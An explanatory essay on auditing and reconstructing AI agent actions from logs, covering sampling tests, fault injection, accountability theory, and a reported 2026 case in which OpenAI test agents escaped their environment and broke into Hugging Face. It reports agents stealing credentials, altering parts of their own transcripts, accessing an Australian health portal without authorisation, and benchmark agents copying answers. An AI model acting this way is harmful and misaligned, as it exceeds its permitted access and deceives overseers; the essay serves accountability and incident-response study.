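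In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes cases in which employees used AI tools without approval. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company, but they are frequently gone before her team starts work. A longer retention period wouldn't have helped some companies, because they searched for three days and then found that they had never stored the logs they thought they had.

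The opposite view is that a log becomes surveillance whatever its original purpose. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data in the first place. The ChatGPT case partly supports him, because users' private conversations became evidence in a dispute between companies that the users had no part in. A court order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete those conversations, but it did not affect customers whose data the company had never stored.

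Keeping records can harm the lender's staff too. A log that shows a clerk approved a refusal after four seconds also shows how long the clerk spent on everything else that day. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed, which would push them to review cases even less carefully. Limiting who can read the log helps, but managers can change access rules later. Deleting the records prevents later misuse even if the rules change.

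The argument for long retention is much stronger for loan decisions than for general chatbot conversations. A loan decision seriously affects a known person, who may need the record to challenge it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gains little from the provider still having the question five years later. For general chatbots, deleting records after 30 days unless a narrow legal hold applies seems a better default, even though some investigations will fail as a result.

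The lender could also let applicants decide how long to keep their own records, by giving each a copy with an inclusion proof. The woman could keep hers for twenty years after the lender destroyed the key. Her copy would have to hide the stranger's name, but it could still show that the payslip came from another application.

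## Testing whether past outputs can be reconstructed

The lender now has protected records and a schedule for deleting them, but nobody has tried to use the records. *Reconstruction* means working out from records how a particular output came about. The lender can test whether this is possible before anyone complains by picking old decisions and asking someone unfamiliar with them to explain them from the records.

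Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, ran a small test of this kind on QuantHarness, their system of AI agents that write and test trading strategies. They gave a language model 44 records of past runs and asked it for the exact location and hash of specific evidence. When the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, the model found everything. With the same files in no order, and the same number of lookups, it found 43.2%. With only the final files, it found 27.6%. Replaying the decisions worked for all 44 runs with the organised files, but for none with the unordered files or the final files alone. A lender that has saved every file could therefore still fail such a test if the files are poorly organised.

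### A test an auditor could run

The auditor starts with a list of letters and payments from the lender's mail and payment systems, and checks the total against the postage bill. Sampling from the log instead would miss any application whose records have vanished. Once the lender has handed over the list, the auditor picks entries with a random number generator.

Each letter then goes to a reader who didn't build the system, such as a clerk from another department. The reader can search the audit trail but can't ask the engineers for help, and has one hour to produce:

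- the full input, including every document the assistant retrieved
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the settings
- the approvals that allowed the assistant to act, and who gave them
- every action the assistant took, with its result

Each answer needs a pointer to the record behind it and a matching hash. A second person checks the answers and opens the scans. In the March case, a reader who reports a payslip showing 1,140 has found the input, but has reconstructed the refusal only if they also noticed that the payslip came from application 31-7720.

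The choice of an hour is a judgement, but time matters. If a fault has affected 4,500 applicants, spending an hour on each would take one person more than two years.

Before running the test, the lender can do a simpler check on paper. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, compared the trace formats of six widely used agent toolkits with a list of seven kinds of evidence. The formats fully supplied between 42.9% and 85.7% of the list, and all six had a gap in their record of the model's reasoning. Solozobov used one worked example per format and did all the classifying alone, so the figures shouldn't be used to rank the products. They do suggest that a lender relying on a toolkit's standard output will fail part of the test because that output lacks some of the necessary evidence.

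### What to measure

The main measure is the share of outputs that readers fully reconstruct, with all four parts correct and within the time limit. Running out of time counts as a failure, as does getting only three parts right.

The robot simulation described earlier shows why the auditor should be strict about this. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* reports that TRACE, a system for logging robots' decisions, achieved 98.1% "decision reconstructability" over 500 simulated cycles. A cycle is supposed to count only if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. But the paper also reports that 23 cycles were not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4%. The 98.1% matches the average score across five scenarios of 100 cycles each. One scenario scored 96.6%, which is impossible if each cycle either counts or doesn't, so incomplete cycles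 probably received partial credit.

Even the 95.4% score is weak evidence of how TRACE would work on real robots, because its designer, Cagri Temel, set the simulation's failure rates himself. These included a 2% chance that the recorded reasons would be cut short and a 2.5% chance that the software would time out while working out what would have made the robot act differently. Temel attributes the incomplete cycles to these two faults, which should affect about 22 cycles in 500, so the score mostly reflects the rates he chose. A simulation can show that logging software copes with the faults its designer anticipated, but it can't reveal others. The score also measures only whether the fields are present, and Temel acknowledges that he hasn't tested whether investigators find the reconstructions useful.

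Three more measures help the lender decide what to repair. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs fully reconstructed within an hour | 466 of 473 (98.5%) |
| Records linked to a case, on one day | 249,000 of 250,000 (99.6%) |
| Broken links by cause (8 in total) | Document version missing from the archive 50%, approval missing 25%, record lost 12.5%, entry unintelligible 12.5% |
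| Time taken | Median 14 minutes, slowest tenth over 41 minutes |

The lender should start with the document archive, which accounts for half of the broken links. It should also examine the 1,000 unlinked records, because each may belong to an application that now looks complete without it.

### How many outputs to draw

If 1% of the lender's outputs are untraceable, the chance that 299 randomly drawn outputs are all traceable is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If all 299 are traceable, the lender can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its outputs are untraceable. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same sample size for pass-fail tests of manufactured goods. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) gives the general formula for the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) after *n* draws without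 a failure.

By this formula, Mao and colleagues' 44 successes out of 44 would support only the claim that fewer than 6.6% of runs are untraceable. The formula also assumes that the runs were drawn randomly and independently, and theirs weren't.

If one draw fails, the sample has to include at least 473 draws. With 1% of outputs untraceable, the chance of at most one failure in 473 draws is 0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷², which is again just under 5%. If two draws fail, the sample has to include at least 628.

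The auditor has to choose the number of draws in advance. Drawing 299, finding one failure, and then drawing another 174 to reach 473 gives the lender two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence from 95% to about 92%. Planning for 473 from the start is usually better. If only one output in a thousand is untraceable, the lender has a 74% chance of passing with 299 draws and no failures allowed, and a 92% chance with 473 draws and one failure allowed.

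The number of applications hardly affects how many need to be tested, unless it is small. Darby calculated that to be 90% confident that US nuclear weapons are 95% reliable, 45 must be tested without a failure if the stockpile is large, and 37 if it holds 100 weapons. By the same calculation, a lender with 100 applications would need only eight fewer tests than a large lender.

Even after a pass, nearly 1% of the lender's applications could be untraceable, which is about 500 people a day. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are untraceable takes 2,995 draws without a failure. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about twenty weeks, compared with three weeks for 473 draws. The result also applies only to applications as a whole, so a claim about refusals alone needs a full sample of refusals.

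Random samples often miss short bursts of record loss. Suppose a ten-minute outage at peak destroyed the records of 3,480 of the 4.5 million applications made in ninety days. A sample of 473 applications would have about a 31% chance of including any of them.

### Breaking the system on purpose

The auditor can look for such losses by causing faults in a copy of the system. The test uses invented applicants so that the auditor knows exactly which records should exist. After each fault, the reader tries to reconstruct the applications that were in progress when it occurred.

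| Fault | How to cause it | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Killed process | Stop the assistant after it fetches a payslip and before it decides | The log shows the request for the payslip and the interruption, and the applicant gets exactly one letter |
| Full disk | Fill the log disk while applications are arriving | The assistant holds refusals and payments, an alarm sounds within a minute, and the sequence numbers have no gap afterwards |
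| Lost log server | Disconnect it for ten minutes at peak | All 17,400 records arrive later, once each, with their original times |
| Shifted clock | Set one machine's clock back an hour | An alarm reports the difference, and the sequence numbers still give the true order |
| Restore from backup | Delete the test log and restore last night's copy | The restored log matches the witness's root, the second machine supplies everything written since, and erased data stay erased |

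Killing a process doesn't reproduce a power cut, so the auditor should also cut the power to a test machine. The clock test matters because a clock that is an hour off can make a letter appear to have been sent before anyone approved it. Restoring a backup can bring back encryption keys that the lender destroyed at an applicant's request, so the lender needs to keep a list of erasures outside the backup and repeat them after every restore.

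The auditor should also repeat each test. At the failure rate of the PostgreSQL crash tests described earlier, the auditor would need 12 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### What people find when they read the logs

Readers also have to understand what they retrieve. For example, a pass or fail on a benchmark doesn't show how an AI agent reached its result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which logs changed how a score should be interpreted. Some scores were too high because web-browsing agents found a benchmark's answers online and copied them, or because coding agents found the finished repair in a project's history. In other cases, a scoring bug led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one benchmark, and overly strict checks of numerical answers led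 them to underestimate Opus 4.5 by 17% on another.

Kirgis and colleagues then examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy. They found faults in 25 of the tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The models' average score for succeeding on a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded.

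Part of that rise was almost guaranteed because the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every model failed. The two averages imply a score of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, and removing the half of a test on which everyone scores close to zero roughly doubles the average. The list of faults, which the researchers checked by hand, is better evidence.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in on these tasks. A company choosing between them on the overall score alone would have missed this difference.

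Disagreements between reviewers are just as useful to the lender's auditor. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, and the two groups agreed on 41. GPT-5 flagged 35, of which the manual check confirmed about two thirds. The auditor should therefore give some letters to two readers and report how often they agree. A language model could do much of the searching cheaply, as it did for Mao and colleagues, but a person should check a sample of its answers.

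Kirgis and colleagues say the most common obstacle is missing context, such as instructions or outcomes absent from the log. They and a companion guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), also advise evaluators to decide on the goal first. The goal determines which errors matter. An auditor looking for swapped payslips should search broadly, because a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss, while a missed case leaves somebody without a loan.

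### The tools auditors have

Software for this work was scarce when Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 audit tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). Of those tools, more than 180 dealt with principles and standards and more than 110 with measuring performance. Only about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a company's data or models, and two helped them communicate their findings. The 2025 version lists 435 tools.

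The researchers found no tools for managing or processing audit data, although one government auditor said that working out what tables and columns meant was 90% of the work. Practitioners also reported that companies often omitted or only partly disclosed model versions and the origins of data, which a reconstruction test requires.

That catalogue stops in September 2023. Kirgis and colleagues describe many new log-analysis tools in 2025, so the software gap has probably narrowed, though the tools still use different formats. Access is harder to fix. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually give access only to people willing to say nice things about the technology.

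### Tidy records that answer nothing

A team that knows what the test involves can pass it without keeping useful records. Suppose the approval form has a box for the reason, and managers always enter "in line with policy". The reader finds every field filled and every link working, and finishes in ten minutes, but still can't tell why the head of lending thought it was safe to send refusals without review.

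Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners for *Accountability Capture* (2025) and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping introduced for accountability. They warn that employees may also learn to evade it.

The choice of questions can also make a system look good. *Brain API* (2026), which describes software that decides which capabilities an agent may use, lists six questions for an auditor to answer from a record alone. All six could be answered from the software's own records, and two from an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests. However, two of the other four concerned alternatives that never reach the ordinary system. The comparison shows what the paper's format adds, but not whether an outside auditor would have asked those questions.

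Having an outsider select cases at random prevents the easiest form of cheating, which is to prepare a few perfect cases for inspection. The draw should cover decisions the lender made before it knew about the test, and the published roots would expose any later changes to those records. The auditor should also keep the questions secret until the draw. Ojewale and colleagues report that auditors often have to disclose their aims in advance to get access to a company's data, which gives the company time to prepare.

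Random selection doesn't help if the records are all equally empty. The auditor then needs questions whose answers differ from case to case and can be checked by someone outside the lender. If 473 approvals contain only three different reasons, the auditor can ask the managers what risks they considered and compare their answers with the file. The auditor can also submit invented applications with known payslips, or ask refused applicants for their own copies.

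## Reconstructing an incident across several organisations

An auditor can test the lender's own records, but an agent's actions also leave records at other organisations. If the assistant requests the woman's credit file, the credit bureau logs the request too, and the lender can't open that log. An investigator may have to combine records from companies that use different clocks and identifiers and may not realise their records describe the same event.

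In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but didn't know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' work but hadn't noticed where they had gone.

### Finding out whose agents they were

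| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing the culprit |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
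| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. *Security incident disclosure* attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of agents and mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company didn't yet know which model the agents used. The company had brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, and it gave an address for security reports.

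OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its test runs, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two inquiries were connected on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The credentials alone did not rule out two separate thefts, but the server name and storage account made that very unlikely.

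The companies might have made this match during that first contact on 17 July if they had compared technical details. Both had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. At Hugging Face, several security tools raised alerts during the intrusion, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

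### Who had which records

| Holder | Records | What the holder couldn't tell from them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, messages between agents, security alerts | What Hugging Face's own machines had recorded |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its data-processing servers and public interface | Which company and which model had sent the commands |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Logs on a rented machine that the agents had used as a base | Why the agents were there |
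| An account on a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name | Files that the agents had left there | Which task the files belonged to |

No single organisation could trace the incident from OpenAI's instructions to the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have identified the model and read its written reasoning, but a transcript may not show everything an action did on another organisation's server.

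### Recovering 17,600 actions

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed the incident. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine at Modal. It used them to work out which commands the agents had run and which answers they had submitted to OpenAI's test. It then matched these actions with its own platform logs.

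An invented example shows why both sets of logs are useful. Suppose the outside machine's log records a request for a file at 10:15:02, and Hugging Face's log records the file leaving its servers at 10:15:03. An investigator with only the first log wouldn't know whether the request had worked. Hugging Face's log alone would show that the file had been sent, but not which program had asked for it or what that program did next.

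Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions this way and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. The daily counts in noze's summary add up to 17,613, of which 4,914 (28%) date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered the production systems. Hugging Face would probably have missed most of these early actions without the logs from Modal. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but investigators can still use failed actions to learn what the agents were looking for. The total is a minimum, because it covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

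Part of the evidence was encrypted. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen passwords and keys as Hugging Face found after it worked out how to decrypt the data.

The company used AI models for much of this work and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because attack logs contain many attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. The lender should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

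### What Hugging Face later corrected

Hugging Face revised its reconstruction after publishing it, and Dubach lists the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside its infrastructure. The difference affects which logs an investigator needs to search and the estimate of how long the stolen credentials were at risk. Hugging Face also withdrew its statement that five customer datasets contained answers to the test, and now says only that their names and files suggest a connection.

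A third correction, on 30 July, concerned people outside both companies. The software on the machine at Modal carried the name of CyberGym, a public benchmark, but an unknown third party had set it up. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using, had no part in OpenAI's test either. Without this correction, readers might have blamed researchers who had only published a benchmark.

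OpenAI also had to clarify its account. On 21 July it attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A week later it said the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026).

Corrections like these are normal when evidence is still coming in, and Dubach argues that the real failure would be to change the claims silently. But correcting the original doesn't update the copies, and noze's summary still includes the claim that the five datasets hold solutions to the test. An investigator should therefore note the date and version of any published reconstruction, as the lender does for its instructions.

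### What METR could and couldn't see

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the evidence it held. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is unusually explicit about the limits of its data.

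The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each from one agent, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates are enough to put events in a rough order, but matching a transcript to a particular entry in Hugging Face's logs would require other evidence.

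To find out how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. If this estimate rests only on those 100 messages, its margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so the true share could be about 85%. Many transcripts had small gaps, and some had been cut off early. An investigator therefore can't conclude from the transcripts alone that an agent did not do something.

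Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a while to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had presented some of the evidence misleadingly.

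METR found that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts at this that it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

The incident couldn't be replayed because OpenAI had locked away the research prototype that did most of the work. This kept a dangerous model out of use, but it also prevented METR from testing what had caused the model's behaviour.

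Some findings are still fairly secure because they don't depend on one company's records. The busiest day was 11 July in both METR's transcripts and Hugging Face's logs, and both show that the agents lost access on 13 July. METR had read Hugging Face's timeline, so the comparison wasn't blind, but the records came from different machines with different owners.

### A notice that took 84 days

Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but nobody noticed when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The portal holds statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and the agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The first notification came 84 days after the access. "It took until September 10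 before there was any notification at all," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the access on 11 August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident. Neither side knew about the access for 54 days, and only OpenAI knew for the next 30. The company attributed those 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

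More time passed after the notice arrived. OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox that staff at the agency, Services Australia, checked once a day. A minister admitted that the inbox also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The following dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. Someone read the email on 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity service, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

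Logs may be deleted during these delays. If an agency kept its logs for 90 days, it would have deleted those from 18 June on 16 September, six days before Services Australia asked its first question. If it kept them for 30 days, it would have deleted them before OpenAI started its review. The agency also needs old logs to rule out problems in other systems. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's agents had contacted three more Australian health and crime-statistics sites, and that the deputy prime minister said these contacts appeared entirely normal. Without the sites' own logs, that conclusion would rest on OpenAI's records alone.

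### How to make such inquiries faster

An outsider could identify who was responsible much sooner if every request from an agent included the name of the company running it, a code for the run and a contact address. The OpenID Foundation's proposal that agents identify themselves as agents would be a step towards this. The Australian agent started with ordinary requests for statistics, so if those requests had included these details, the portal's log could have contained OpenAI's name from the first visit.

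Such identifiers wouldn't have helped Hugging Face as much. The agents reached it through other people's machines and accounts, and an agent that has escaped from a test has little reason to label itself. A network gateway can add the label without the agent's cooperation, but only to traffic that passes through it. The label also needs a signature, or an attacker could put OpenAI's name on their own requests.

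Identifiers also matter within a single company. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for one internal server, so the login alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. METR at first mistook one name on the message board for a project phase, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name.

The next improvement is a case identifier that both sides store. The lender's assistant could attach a random code to its request for the woman's credit file, and the credit bureau could log it with its answer. An investigator could then find both records with one search each. The code shouldn't be the application number, because then the bureau would learn more than it needs to. Once an inquiry starts, the companies should agree on one reference number for the incident and use it in every message, so that forwarding a report doesn't create a new case.

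Without a shared code, investigators have to match records by time, so the clocks must agree. At the lender's peak of 29 records a second, a bureau clock that could be a minute fast or slow would leave up to 3,480 records as possible matches for one request. Time zones cause larger errors. Hugging Face's first recovered action, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, was at 7:28 pm on 8 July in San Francisco. OpenAI dates the agents' first access to the internet to 8 July. From the dates alone, an investigator couldn't tell whether both events happened on the same evening. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's technical report does, and time zones might explain that too. Logs should use UTC, and companies should record how far off each machine's clock was when they copied its logs.

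Each organisation also needs a contact address where somebody reads incoming reports at all hours, and a second route if nobody answers. Dubach suggests testing the route in advance. The lender could send its suppliers a test message twice a year and see how long they take to reply.

The first notice can go out before the investigation is finished. Services Australia could have started with the date and time, the page affected, the addresses the requests came from and somebody to phone. OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, published six days after the email, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". Delaying public reports is sensible because they could help other attackers before anyone has fixed the weakness, but that isn't a reason to delay telling the victim.

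Finally, everyone involved should copy their logs before they repair anything. When OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July, two weeks before it understood the incident, it preserved the server's storage. It also copied the files in the outside storage account before having them removed, and those files contained the credentials that connected the two inquiries. Both companies later rebuilt affected machines, which can erase anything that hasn't been copied. Responders sometimes have to contain an attack before they can make a full copy, but they can often disconnect a machine and leave its disk alone.

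### Who should hold the records

Dubach argues that each party should keep logs that allow the others to reconstruct the sequence of events. This seems better than keeping all the records in one place. A shared archive would contain working credentials, private data and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. Separate records are also better evidence, because one company can't change all of them. Tamper-evident storage protects each company's log against later changes, but it doesn't help outsiders if the company decides which parts they see.

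The METR investigation shows how much that decision can matter. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search tends to find agents whose role the company already understands. After METR raised questions about how OpenAI had built the dataset, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says the additional data substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise and expand its report. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but a less persistent investigator might have published after the first visit.

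OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,300 transcripts it selected are a small part of the whole, even if they are the relevant ones. It could make the selection easier to check by fixing a complete list of the runs on the first day, with a hash of each transcript, and giving the list to the investigator. The investigator could then draw some of the unselected transcripts at random. A stronger test would be to draw a few hundred actions from Hugging Face's logs and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. This is the same precaution as choosing the lender's test cases from its outgoing mail instead of its log.

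Victims also choose what to disclose. Hugging Face had an interest in showing that the damage was limited, and noze noted in July that no outside forensic report had yet confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so the public depends on OpenAI to disclose what CrowdStrike learned.

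METR took no payment apart from the free credits, and it reports that OpenAI made no important redactions other than those METR marks. It also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging future cooperation, but it stands by its conclusions. Outsiders can reasonably rely on them for how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, which the investigators examined closely.

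They are much less useful for judging OpenAI. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 24 July Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called on the company to share far more detail. OpenAI did publish more, but it set the dates that METR could examine, and the agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. OpenAI's account is still the only source on why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

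## How records support accountability, and where they fall short

METR had no power to make OpenAI's on-call staff explain why they let the test continue on 27 June, and more transcripts wouldn't have changed that. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do, separates three questions that people often treat as one after an incident: what happened, what caused it, and who has to answer for it. The lender can use its records to establish what happened to the woman's application, and replays to test what caused it. Making somebody answer for it also requires a person or institution with the standing to ask.

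### The actor and the forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes accountability as a relation between an *actor*, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a *forum*, which can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. Chappidi and colleagues apply this account to algorithms. They note that the demand for an explanation can come from an organisation's own code of conduct or from an outside regulator.

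The woman could take her complaint to the lender's complaints department, an ombudsman or a court. Each step in Bovens's account requires different records.

| Step | In the woman's case | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The lender explains how it came to refuse her | The input, the request for the payslip and the output |
| Questions | The ombudsman asks why nobody reviewed the letter | The approval of 4 February, with its reason and conditions |
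| Judgement | The ombudsman compares the lender's conduct with a standard | The lending rules and instructions in force in March |
| Consequences | The lender reconsiders her loan and repairs the fault | A list of other affected applicants, and later records showing that the repair worked |

An ombudsman with perfect records could explain, question and judge, but would achieve nothing if the lender could ignore the ruling. The chance to ask questions also matters, because a lender that only published a full account of the March mistake on its website would be transparent, but nobody could make it explain why the assistant had access to every applicant's documents.

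In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues argue that principles such as transparency are ineffective unless someone can hold an organisation to account for breaking them. They propose asking who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and through what mechanism. A policy that makes the head of lending "responsible for AI" covers only the first of these questions.

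### Many hands

Suppose the ombudsman asks who was at fault. A developer wrote a document tool that accepted any application number. A security engineer gave the assistant read access to all applicants' files, and the head of lending allowed refusals to go out without review. The provider supplied a model that may have swapped two digits. If any one of them had acted differently, the woman probably wouldn't have received that letter, so each can blame the others.

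When many people contribute to a system, there may be no single person whose fault matches the harm it causes. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), borrowing the term from political theory. She worried that no one would answer for such harm, and that people would get used to blaming the computer or treating bugs as unavoidable.

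In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh treat an automated decision as one part of a process that starts when an organisation commissions a system and continues through building the model, using it and investigating the results. They call a system *reviewable* if the organisation keeps suitable records at every stage. Chappidi and colleagues, who include Cobbe and Singh, distinguish records *from* a system, which describe what it did, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, test criteria and staff training manuals. Kroll's broad definition of traceability covers both.

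A forum judges the conduct of people, not software, so it needs the records about the system. The ombudsman needs to know who gave the assistant access to every file, and whether anyone had proposed a narrower permission and been turned down because it would take another month to build. The lender can take each event in the log that contributed to the harm, ask who could have prevented it, and look for the record of that person's choice.

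If twelve managers approve a deployment, each may assume that another has read the risk assessment, so collecting more signatures won't necessarily improve accountability. The approval form should state what each person checked.

### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if something went wrong. After watching the car's video, in which Herzberg appears suddenly out of the dark, Tempe's police chief said the crash would have been hard to avoid.

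The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the driving system's data to reach a different view. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
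| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object and expected her to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It went back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second pause began |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
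| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was roughly 110 metres from the pedestrian when it first detected her. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it couldn't tell that she was steadily crossing the road. The software's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because the system raised too many false alarms.

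The video would show none of this. The logs also don't record why Uber chose such a design, and the NTSB needed documents and interviews to learn about the company's decisions. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In October 2017 it had cut from two operators per car to one. Managers could review recordings of the operators to see whether they were watching the road, but rarely did.

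The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

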